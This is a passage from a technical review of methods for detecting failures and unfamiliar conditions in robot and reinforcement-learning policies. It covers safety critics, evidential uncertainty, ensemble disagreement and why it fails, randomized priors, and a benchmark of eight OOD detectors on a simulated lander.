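Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) took this dependence further in *SMARLA*, a monitor for reinforcement-learning agents. They ran each agent, labelled its episodes as safe or unsafe, and trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) to predict violations from the agent's own estimates of future reward. The monitor treats two states as identical if the agent's estimates for every action fall into the same bins. If bins are 10 wide, for instance, estimates of 42 and 47 for the same action are equivalent. Across three standard test problems, the monitor predicted violations about halfway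 through an episode with few false alarms. But if the agent's estimates are the same for a dangerous new state as for a safe old one, the monitor can't tell the two apart either.

Failure examples from some tasks may help detect failures on others. *SAFE* introduces a detector for robot policies that follow language instructions, trained on the policy's internal features from successful and failed runs. The paper tests the detector on tasks that were not in its training data and reports better detection than with the other methods tried. *ActProbe* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports that SAFE raised its alarm only after the failure had happened.

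### An ensemble that estimates risk

Ensembles did better in a study of reinforcement learning on a real robot. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used them to estimate how dangerous an action is rather than to choose actions. The robot keeps learning as it works. Before it acts, a *safety critic* estimates how likely the proposed action is to lead to a safety violation. If the estimate is too high, a recovery policy trained on human-controlled corrections takes over until the proposed actions are acceptable again.

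The critic learns from the target

$$y_t = c_t + (1-c_t)\,0.99\,\hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs at that step and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Q}$ is the critic's estimate for the next step. A violation now has a value of 1, a certain violation one step ahead has a value of 0.99, and one 50 steps ahead has a value of about 0.61. Training labels come from simulator measurements such as the positions of objects, or from people who marked the moment of failure in recordings of the real robot. Unlike the labels in the candy-picking study, they don't depend on the monitor's own score.

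Shithil and Liu used three tasks. Two were in simulation, where the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, or carry a square nut to a peg. In the third, a real arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching other parts of a motherboard. For the shifted conditions, they changed the camera angle and the arrangement of the blocks, misaligned the nut and peg, and added unfamiliar objects and cables around the USB port.

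The study compared four critics: a single network, a network with *dropout*, an ensemble of five separately initialised critics, and a critic that used evidential estimation. The dropout method runs one network ten times, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

### Evidential uncertainty

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a way to get an estimate and its uncertainty from one pass through one network. The network outputs four numbers: a prediction $m$ and three others, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe the uncertainty around it. One can think of $\nu$ as the number of imaginary observations behind the prediction. Two kinds of uncertainty follow:

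$$\text{noise in the data} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{uncertainty in the prediction} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

More data would reduce the second kind, which researchers call *epistemic uncertainty*, but not the first.

In Shithil and Liu's critic, $m$ represents risk on a logarithmic scale, and $m=-2$ corresponds to a risk of about 12%. Suppose two actions have this risk, with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$. The first has $\nu=10$, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.05, and the second has $\nu=0.5$, which gives 1.0. The threshold on the USB task is 0.45, so the robot carries out the first action but hands the second to the recovery policy, even though their estimated risks are equally low.

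During training, a penalty discourages the network from claiming strong evidence for a wrong prediction:

$$|z-m|\,(2\nu+\alpha),$$

where $z$ is the correct target. If the prediction is off by 2, the penalty is 46 for the first action and 8 for the second. The network therefore learns to report little evidence where it tends to be wrong.

But this penalty applies only to training examples, so the network could still output a high $\nu$ for an unfamiliar input. In a simple test, Amini and colleagues trained a network on a cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its uncertainty did grow outside that range. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) found gaps in the mathematics and called the method a heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty.

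Shithil and Liu checked whether the uncertainty depended on the amount of training data. They collected 200 failures in which the USB connector got stuck between two neighbouring ports, then trained critics on 10%, 50% or all of them. On 50 further failures from the same place, more training data lowered the uncertainty. A designer would want this behaviour, but the test covered only one familiar type of failure.

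### Results under shift

The study's main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic flags and the share of safe runs that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Task and conditions | Single critic | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
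| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The evidential critic came first in every row and the ensemble second, often close behind. The ensemble was slower, taking about 8 milliseconds per decision on the real robot, compared with 2.6 for the evidential critic.

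Balanced accuracy combines missed failures with false alarms. The ensemble looks worse when the two are separated. Each cell below shows the missed-failure rate, then the false-alarm rate, under shifted conditions.

| Task | Single critic | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks | 39% / 29% | 46% / 16% | 37% / 15% | 27% / 12% |
| Nut | 62% / 41% | 45% / 46% | 66% / 15% | 52% / 17% |
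| USB | 49% / 35% | 60% / 23% | 57% / 15% | 43% / 9% |

In familiar conditions, the ensemble missed far fewer failures than the single critic, for example 18% against 42% on the USB task. Under shift, it missed about as many as the single critic on the blocks task and more on the other two. Its higher balanced accuracy came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. A lower alarm threshold could reduce missed failures by allowing more false alarms, but someone would have to know to lower it before the conditions changed.

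Most of the evidential critic's gain on the USB task also came from fewer false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was 0.16 higher than the single critic's, but its missed-failure rate was only six points lower, at 43%. On the blocks, it improved detection substantially but still missed more than a quarter of all failures.

These gains depended on the uncertainty estimate. When Shithil and Liu used only the evidential critic's risk estimate, its balanced accuracy under shift was about the same as the single critic's. False alarms on the shifted USB task fell from 36% to 9% when they added the uncertainty estimate, which is puzzling. The robot switches to recovery if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so adding the uncertainty condition can't reduce alarms if the risk threshold stays the same. The risk threshold may have been higher in the combined version, but they don't explain the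 difference.

The evidential critic also helped during learning on the real robot. Over three three-hour sessions, the full method averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 32 without the uncertainty estimate and 35 with the single critic. The final policies succeeded in 83%, 66% and 68% of runs, respectively. The ensemble was not part of this experiment, so its effect on the number of unsafe events is unknown.

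AUROC needs a clear definition of a bad case, as a separate test again shows. On the shifted USB task, the ensemble's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.89, although the ensemble missed 57% of failures. The paper doesn't specify which cases this AUROC separates. If it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, both figures can easily be true.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that each copy in the candy-picking study proposes an action, whereas a critic estimates risk. The study's alarm can therefore go off only when the five copies disagree, but five critics can also raise an alarm by agreeing that an action is dangerous. Disagreement among critics is also more likely to indicate an error, because risk has one correct value for a given state, action and policy, while a robot may have several good ways to grasp a candy.

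The training data also differed, since the five candy-picking policies learned only from demonstrations, while Shithil and Liu's critics learned from labelled failures. That difference may matter more than whether a method uses an ensemble. In the candy-picking study, the barrier function was a single network trained on failures, and it far outscored the five policies, even allowing for labels that favoured it.

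Failure data don't remove every shared error. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, point out that a neural network is a continuous function, so a critic that rates a safe state correctly can also rate a nearby unsafe state as safe. They trained several critics with different starting weights on the same batches of data. The different weights add no information about the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so all the critics could put it in the wrong place.

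The kind of shift probably explains less. Ahmed and Begum moved objects by a few centimetres, while the shifted USB scenes were far from the training data in the critic's internal features, at a distance above 8.5 compared with an average of about 1.2 for familiar scenes. Networks might disagree more on such unusual inputs, but Shithil and Liu's ensemble didn't need a large shift to work, since it was more accurate in familiar conditions than in shifted ones on all three tasks.

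Disagreement between policies can also help detect failures if researchers measure it differently. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies that, like the candy-picking ones, turn random numbers into actions step by step. They gave a small ensemble the same partly formed action and compared the direction in which each network would move it next, with more weight on the later steps. Networks that start from different random numbers may finish with different but equally good grasps, which this method, unlike a comparison of finished actions, doesn't count as disagreement. Its overall accuracy in detecting failures was eight percentage points higher than that of existing methods. Overall accuracy can hide missed failures, as in the invented checks A and B, but the result suggests that copies of a policy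 don't always fail in agreement.

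## Why separately trained networks can agree without evidence

Ahmed and Begum blamed the poor result of their five-policy ensemble on policies that output the same wrong action. Such agreement is different from high confidence. Confidence is the probability that one network gives to its own answer, while agreement is measured by comparing the answers of several networks. For example, four networks could all choose to turn a car left, each with low confidence, when the correct action is to turn right.

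| Probability of "left" from each network | Low-confidence alarm | Disagreement alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | silent | silent |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | sounds | silent |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | silent | sounds |

An alarm based only on disagreement would miss cases where all the networks predict 50%, as well as cases where they all predict 99%. Adding an alarm for predictions near 50% would catch the first kind of case but still miss the second.

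### High confidence far from the data

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If you move away from the training data in a straight line, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. From then on, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate.

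A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes whose scores differ by $g$, the higher-scoring class gets the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

A gap of 2 between the two class scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%. If the region's linear function has no constant offset, the gap at ten times the distance from the origin is 20, and the other class has a probability of about one in 500 million. Confidence rises only because the gap grows with distance, without any new evidence about the distant inputs.

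Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther away in almost any direction. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which they consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the problem appear farther from the data. If the constant is 10, the gap of 20 shrinks back to 2, but it returns to 20 at ten times the distance.

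The researchers tested this by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But after they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

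Training can reduce the effect. Also training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise reduced the share of overconfident answers in the valid range from 99.9% to 3.4%. The median scaling factor rose only from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence still occurred, but at larger scaling factors.

Using an ensemble doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will be detected. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that under mild conditions the usual uncertainty measures, including the variance among ensemble members, approach a fixed level as an input feature grows. Suppose each of five networks becomes almost certain of some class. If they split three to two, they disagree, but by about the same amount whether the feature is a hundred or a thousand times its normal size. If all five choose the same class, the disagreement stays near zero however extreme the input becomes.

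### A question the training data cannot answer

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs at extreme distances. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which the unfamiliar input is not extreme but the training data don't contain the answer.

For example, a robot has only worked in building A, where pushing a lever opens a gate half the time, at random. In building B, either every push opens the gate or none does, depending on a hidden bit $J$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot must predict what a push will do in building B.

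The results from building A are equally probable under both values of $J$. After $n$ pushes there, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(J=1 \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \left(\frac12\right)^n}{\frac12 \cdot \left(\frac12\right)^n + \frac12 \cdot \left(\frac12\right)^n} = \frac12.$$

The probability stays at one half whether there are ten pushes or ten million. A single push in building B would show which answer is correct. If the gates in B also malfunction 10% of the time, one push in which the gate works normally raises the probability of the correct answer to only 90%, and three such pushes raise it to about 99.9%.

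More data from the training range can even increase the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. In another of Young's constructions, two hypotheses make identical predictions inside the training range but different ones outside it. Increasing the number of training points from 2 to 32 left both hypotheses exactly as probable as before, but this part of the uncertainty about a value outside the range rose by about a quarter.

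This contradicts the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would reduce. The uncertainty about building B is due to missing knowledge, but more data from building A never reduces it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. An engineer can use this distinction to decide whether to collect more data from the same source or switch to a different one.

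A small overlap between the sources might not help much. If one training example in a million comes from building B, a dataset of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing none from that building.

### When every network learns to hedge

The standard measure of disagreement compares the uncertainty of the average prediction with the average uncertainty of the members. For $M$ networks that give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$, it is

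$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

In the version of building B where the gates misbehave 10% of the time, half the networks in an ideal ensemble would predict a 90% chance that a push there works, and the other half would predict 10%. The average is 50%, so $D = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$, which is exactly the uncertainty due to not knowing $J$. But if every network predicts 50%, then $D = 0.693 - 0.693 = 0$.

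Good training produces the second outcome. Young considers networks trained on many simulated tasks, each with its own hidden bit. After each prediction, the networks receive the correct answer for building B. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Always predicting 50% gives an average penalty of 0.693, while always predicting 90% gives 1.204. Since only 50% minimizes the average penalty, every well-trained network converges on it, whatever its starting weights. Young proves that disagreement between the networks then falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

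An experiment with ensembles of eight small networks closely matched the theory. The average disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, about a thousandth of the true value of 0.368.

A low-confidence alarm would still catch this case, because each network predicts 50%. A policy that outputs a single number can't trigger that alarm, because it reports no confidence. Suppose the correct steering angle is 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, depending on a hidden bit, and training penalises the squared error. Always steering right gives an average penalty of 800, whereas steering straight ahead gives 400. Well-trained copies would therefore all steer straight ahead, which is wrong in both cases, and neither their outputs nor a comparison between them would indicate any uncertainty.

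### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Ordinary ensembles usually learn from one fixed dataset that has no answers for building B, so training does not push the networks towards the same hedged prediction there. Young studies this situation in a linear model that predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and has more weights than training examples.

Suppose the model has two inputs and the second was zero in every training example:

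$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so $w_2$ never moves from its random starting value. All the networks can fit the training data perfectly and still have different values of $w_2$. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance among the predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2,$$

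where $x_\perp$ is the part of the new input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce.

Now let the new input be $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, so its unseen part has length 2. If the true value of $w_2$ is 5, the right answer is 10. The table compares this case with one where the second input does not matter.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | True weight $w_2$ | Right answer | Average prediction | Spread (standard deviation) |
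|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | about 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 2 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the spread ten times larger but doesn't bring the average prediction closer to 10. An alarm threshold of 1 would miss the error at the smaller scale. At the larger scale it would catch the error, but it would also give a false alarm when the second input is irrelevant. The true weight doesn't appear in the variance formula, so the spread can't show whether the unfamiliar part of the input matters.

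Young concludes that this disagreement reflects a training setting instead of missing knowledge. Young is right about the size of the spread, but it still grows with the unseen part of the input. Changing $\alpha$ multiplies every spread by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so it wouldn't affect the AUROC. In this model, an ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs reasonably well even though its spread doesn't reliably estimate error.

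*Weight decay*, a common training setting, would remove even that disagreement. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the example, the data don't counteract this pull on $w_2$, so with enough training $w_2$ would end up at zero in all the networks and they would agree exactly.

Young checked the formula with 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. For starting scales between about 0.03 and 10, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

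The formula also covers a shift that changes the correct answer without producing unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every model learned $y = 3x_1$ in training, but the true relation is now $y = -3x_1$. For the input $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 0$, every model predicts 12 when the right answer is −12. The input has no unseen part, so the spread is exactly zero at every starting scale. This is like the mirrored camera that Wibowo and colleagues described, where a familiar image came to mean the opposite.

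### How far the results extend to deep networks

Neither of Young's two settings quite describes a typical robot policy. The hedging result requires a unique best answer at the unfamiliar input and training that reaches it. The variance formula requires a linear model that fits noise-free data exactly. Deep networks, by contrast, learn their own features, and engineers often stop training early. Young argues that practical ensembles fall between the two settings, but the experiments cover only small artificial problems.

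*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found a similar loss of disagreement in larger networks that process connected data such as molecules and roads. One task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the true speed, with lower scores being better. An ensemble of five scored 2.39, hardly better than a single network's 2.51 and much worse than the 1.37 of a forecast that was the same everywhere. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate than that forecast's, but it was overconfident because its spread was low almost everywhere, even far from the measured points.

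On most of the other seven datasets, the ensembles did slightly better than single networks, mainly because their predictions were more accurate. In classification, they gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network, while ensembles in well-known image studies gave them about 20% more. Vieira and colleagues link the small gain to the way graph networks repeatedly average information from neighbouring points, which makes the ensemble members more alike. An ensemble of camera-based policies without this averaging might stay more diverse.

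Disagreement can also be a good indicator of error under a real shift. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in a climate simulation. As climate change altered the ocean temperatures and winds, rising disagreement reliably signalled rising errors, but the networks' estimates of noise in the data became less reliable.

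An ensemble has no built-in way to recognise such a shift. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring disagreement doesn't involve comparing a new input with the training inputs. Disagreement rises only if the members happen to respond differently. In the paper's tests on simulated car aerodynamics, ensembles did generally disagree more where the errors were larger. The paper also tests a method that measures distance from learned reference points, but this method relies on the network's own features and so has the same weakness as the candy-picking monitor's recognizability score.

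A more direct approach is to measure how often two networks make the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) defines *wrong agreement* as the share of cases in which both networks give the same wrong answer, and *wrong disagreement* as the share in which they give different wrong answers. Of these two kinds of error, comparing the networks' answers misses only wrong agreement.

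They measured both on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of ensemble. Members of the "related" ensembles were blends of two networks that started from the same weights and trained on different halves of the data. Members of the "separate" ensembles started from different weights. The last two columns show wrong agreement as a fraction of all cases in which both networks were wrong.

| Network type | Wrong agreement, related | Wrong agreement, separate | Matching share of joint errors, related | Matching share of joint errors, separate |
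|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet | 19.7% | 10.5% | 81% | 56% |
| VGG | 19.6% | 11.2% | 82% | 60% |
| Simple fully connected | 24.5% | 18.5% | 60% | 47% |

Different starting weights nearly halved wrong agreement for the two convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG. But when two separately started networks of these types were both wrong, they still gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. With nine wrong classes, random errors would match about 11% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why programs fail on the same inputs, and these figures show that trained networks also tend to give the same wrong answers, at least on ordinary test images. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only two ensembles of separately started networks for each design.

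### A different prior for each network

One way to create disagreement where data are missing is to build it in. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a fixed, randomly chosen function to every member of an ensemble:

$$Q_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x).$$

Here $f_k$ is the trainable network and $p_k$, the prior, is a random network that never changes. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. If the right value at a familiar state is 0 and two members have priors of 3 and −2 there, their trainable networks learn −3 and 2. At an unseen state, training has not taught the trainable networks to cancel the priors, so the sums are likely to differ.

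Osband and colleagues, who wanted agents to explore, give an example of agreement without evidence. If an agent has never received a reward, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict a value of zero for every state, including states the agent has never visited. Training each member on a different random sample of the agent's experience doesn't help, because every reward in every sample is zero. With random priors, some members are likely to predict a positive value for an unvisited state, which gives the agent a reason to visit it.

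Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise and weights, a version of the method that also adds random noise to each member's training data and penalizes large trained weights gives exactly the right uncertainty. In the earlier example, suppose a designer expects unseen weights to have a standard deviation of about 5 and draws the priors accordingly. The predictions at the new input then have a standard deviation of 10, so the right answer of 10 is only one standard deviation from their average. With an ordinary starting scale of 0.1, it was 50 standard deviations away.

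The method can therefore expose a shared error caused by a missing part of the input. The designer still has to choose the scale of 5, because the training data contain no information about it. The priors wouldn't help in Young's hedging example, because training on answers for building B would push every sum to 50%. They also wouldn't help when a familiar input changes meaning, because every sum would still fit the old data.

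*Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) replaces the random priors with ones designed to make the members' initial estimates as different as possible. On standard control and exploration problems, agents with these priors needed less experience to learn than agents with random priors. These results don't measure how many failures the resulting disagreement would catch.

### Shortcuts and deliberate diversity

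Sometimes the relevant feature appears in the training data, but always alongside a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" was a shortcut for "get the coin".

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested how shortcuts affect disagreement between the networks in an ensemble. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three groups. In some versions, they coloured the whole image according to its group, and in others, they coloured only a single pixel. They then showed the networks plain images of zeros, which belong to none of the groups.

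When nearly all the training images had a coloured background, the members chose different groups with near certainty, so their disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, the disagreement was mixed and mostly weaker. This is plausibly because a network that relies on colour has no rule for images without it, so each network classifies them in its own way. The published results cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, and an alarm might catch a smaller share of all the zeros.

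Shortcuts don't reliably cause disagreement. When every training image had the coloured pixel, the networks began to agree again as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues also note that all the networks may adopt the same shortcut, in which case they would agree. Their test removed the colour. A harder test would keep the colour but make it misleading. If all three networks rely on colour, they would probably all give the same wrong answer for a 2 marked with the colour of the 7-to-9 group.

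The variance formula gives another reason for agreement. Suppose a linear model has one input for the end of the level and one for the coin, and the two were always equal in training. If the target equals their shared value, the two weights must add up to 1, but the data don't determine how to divide them. When the weights start at a scale of 0.1, nearly every member gives each input a weight of about 0.5. At the end of a level without a coin, the members therefore all predict about 0.5, with a spread of only 0.07, although the right answer is 0. Random priors with a scale of 1 would increase the spread to about 0.7.

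Other researchers train the members to be different. Wimmer and colleagues mention methods that add a diversity term to the training objective, and others that use OOD data during training. For CoinRun, a designer could penalise members for choosing the same action in unlabelled levels where the coin is in an unusual place, while requiring all of them to succeed in the original levels. One member might then learn to run to the end and another to follow the coin. If the coin moved after deployment, their actions would differ and raise an alarm.

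This approach can expose a shared shortcut only if the original data contain another cue that also works and the extra levels separate the two. If the coin were invisible to the policy, diversity would not help, since every member would have to rely on the end of the level. The approach may also increase false alarms, because a member can avoid the penalty by relying on something irrelevant, such as the background.

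## Eight detectors of unfamiliar conditions on a simulated lander

Unlike a second policy, an OOD detector does not need to determine the right action. In reinforcement learning, it can use the state, the action, what followed, and the pattern of all three over the last few steps, rather than just a single image. Researchers have tested such detectors on small control tasks for several years, and ensembles seemed to do best at first.

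### Two earlier benchmarks

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, control a pendulum and play the video game Pong. They then altered the physics of the first two tasks, for example by changing gravity or the length of the pole, and corrupted the images in Pong. They kept the versions in which the trained policy failed and tested whether three measures of uncertainty could distinguish them from the original: ensemble disagreement, dropout, and a dropout variant called DropConnect, which randomly switches off connections within the network.

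They judged ensembles the best of the three, but the margin was small. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble averaged an AUROC of 0.883 over five trials and DropConnect averaged 0.880. On the pendulum, dropout did best. On Pong, the ensemble was much better at detecting motion blur, but DropConnect scored higher on 4 of the 11 corrupted versions.

The policy failed in every version they tested, so their results at least concern changes that did harm. But they left out changes the policy could handle, so we can't tell how often an alarm would stop a policy unnecessarily.

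Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the usual test faults were too simple. Random noise is independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes a similar error every time. They trained policies with random noise already present and changed only its pattern partway through an episode, for example to

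$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where each noise value $Y_t$ depends on the previous one, $\phi$ sets how strongly, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. The overall strength of the noise stayed the same.

The leading detector at the time was a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state and flags large prediction errors. Its average AUROC was only 0.59 when the patterned noise affected the observations. DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues that calculates statistics over ten-step windows, did better in 17 of 18 such settings. On severe faults of the older kind, the dynamics model usually did better. With severe noise added to the actions in the cart task, for example, it scored 0.98 and DEXTER scored 0.55. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on which faults researchers test it on.

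### Nine faults and one policy

OOD-RL-Bench covers a wider range of faults. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated it on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. It can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The researchers trained one policy for 210,000 steps, until it landed reliably enough to count as solving the task, and used it unchanged in every test.

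They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps each. They then collected 20 runs with each of nine faults. The fault always began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it.

| Fault | What changes from step 166 | Where the fault acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading gets random noise | Recording |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly fall to zero | Recording |
| Broken correlations | Some readings change places in time and no longer fit the others | Recording |
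| Regime switch | The readings shift and spread out | Recording |
| Delayed observations | Readings come from up to ten steps earlier | Recording |
| Stuck actuator | The craft sometimes repeats an old engine action and ignores the policy | Live flight |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state is larger than normal | Live flight |
| Scaled dynamics for one action | The same, but only when the main engine fires | Live flight |
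| Gradual drift | The scaling grows over 200 steps | Live flight |

For the first five faults, the researchers edited the recorded observations after the policy had flown a normal run. The other four faults acted during the flight, so the policy had to respond to them.

### How the detectors score a step

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state is from the average clean state. It allows for how much each reading normally varies and for which readings vary together:

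$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean data, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but without the correction the first scores about 4 and the second 80. The second point is more unusual because the two readings normally rise and fall together.

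The method assumes that the clean data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. A leg-contact reading is 0 in flight and 1 on the ground. If half of the clean readings are 0 and half are 1, their average is 0.5. A faulty reading of 0.5 then gets the lowest possible score, although a working sensor never produces it.

*Density estimation* avoids this problem by placing a small bump on each of the $n$ clean examples $x_i$. The score is high where the average height of the bumps is low:

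$$z = -\log\left(\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} B_h(x-x_i)\right).$$

Here $B_h$ is a bump of width $h$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With narrow bumps at 0 and 1, a reading of 0.5 has a low density and a high score. However, the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of readings.

*Ensemble disagreement* works differently here than in the candy-picking study. The $M$ models don't choose actions. Each one predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the spread of the predictions $\hat s^{(m)}$ around their average $\bar s$:

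$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\right\rVert^2.$$

The *probabilistic dynamics model* also uses several networks, but each one outputs a range of possible next states. The detector draws samples $\hat s^{(m,k)}$ from these ranges and measures how far the closest one is from the state $s_{t+1}$ that actually followed:

$$z = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}\right\rVert^2.$$

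Only the dynamics model uses the actual outcome. Suppose three predictions of the craft's next height are 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 metres, and the craft drops to 7.5. Their disagreement is less than 0.01, because the predictions nearly match. The dynamics model's score is $(7.5-8.9)^2 = 1.96$. Ensemble disagreement can rise only later, if the fault takes the craft into states where the predictions differ.

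One of the other four detectors calculates averages, slopes and similar statistics over a recent window, much as DEXTER does. Another, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each input, then flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. The third, a cumulative sum, adds up small deviations so that a lasting shift eventually stands out. The fourth, Lyapunov divergence, finds the most similar stretch of clean flight and measures how quickly the current flight moves away from it.

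### A detector that measured the time

A landing changes as it goes on, so a detector's scores change even when nothing is wrong. Comparing the scores before and after step 166 of a faulty run therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the fault. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by treating clean runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. A useful detector should get about 0.5 on this test, since there is nothing to detect. Lyapunov divergence got 0.812, and density estimation got 0.376 because it rated the later steps as more ordinary than the earlier ones.

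Their *matched-time* comparison therefore sets the detector's scores from step 166 onwards in a faulty run against its scores from the same steps of a clean run. If a detector's score rises from 2 to 5 during every flight, with or without a fault, comparing scores from before and after the fault begins gives a perfect AUROC of 1, while the matched comparison gives 0.5.

With this change, the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent detection ability came from the passage of time. The dynamics model's average AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

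### Results by fault

| Fault | Best-ranked detector | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Sensor noise | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
| Broken correlations | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Time-series statistics | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Density estimation | 0.997 |
| Scaled dynamics | Dynamics model | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | Density estimation | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Dynamics model | 0.869 |
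| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 0.697 |
| Scaled dynamics for one action | Dynamics model | 0.636 |

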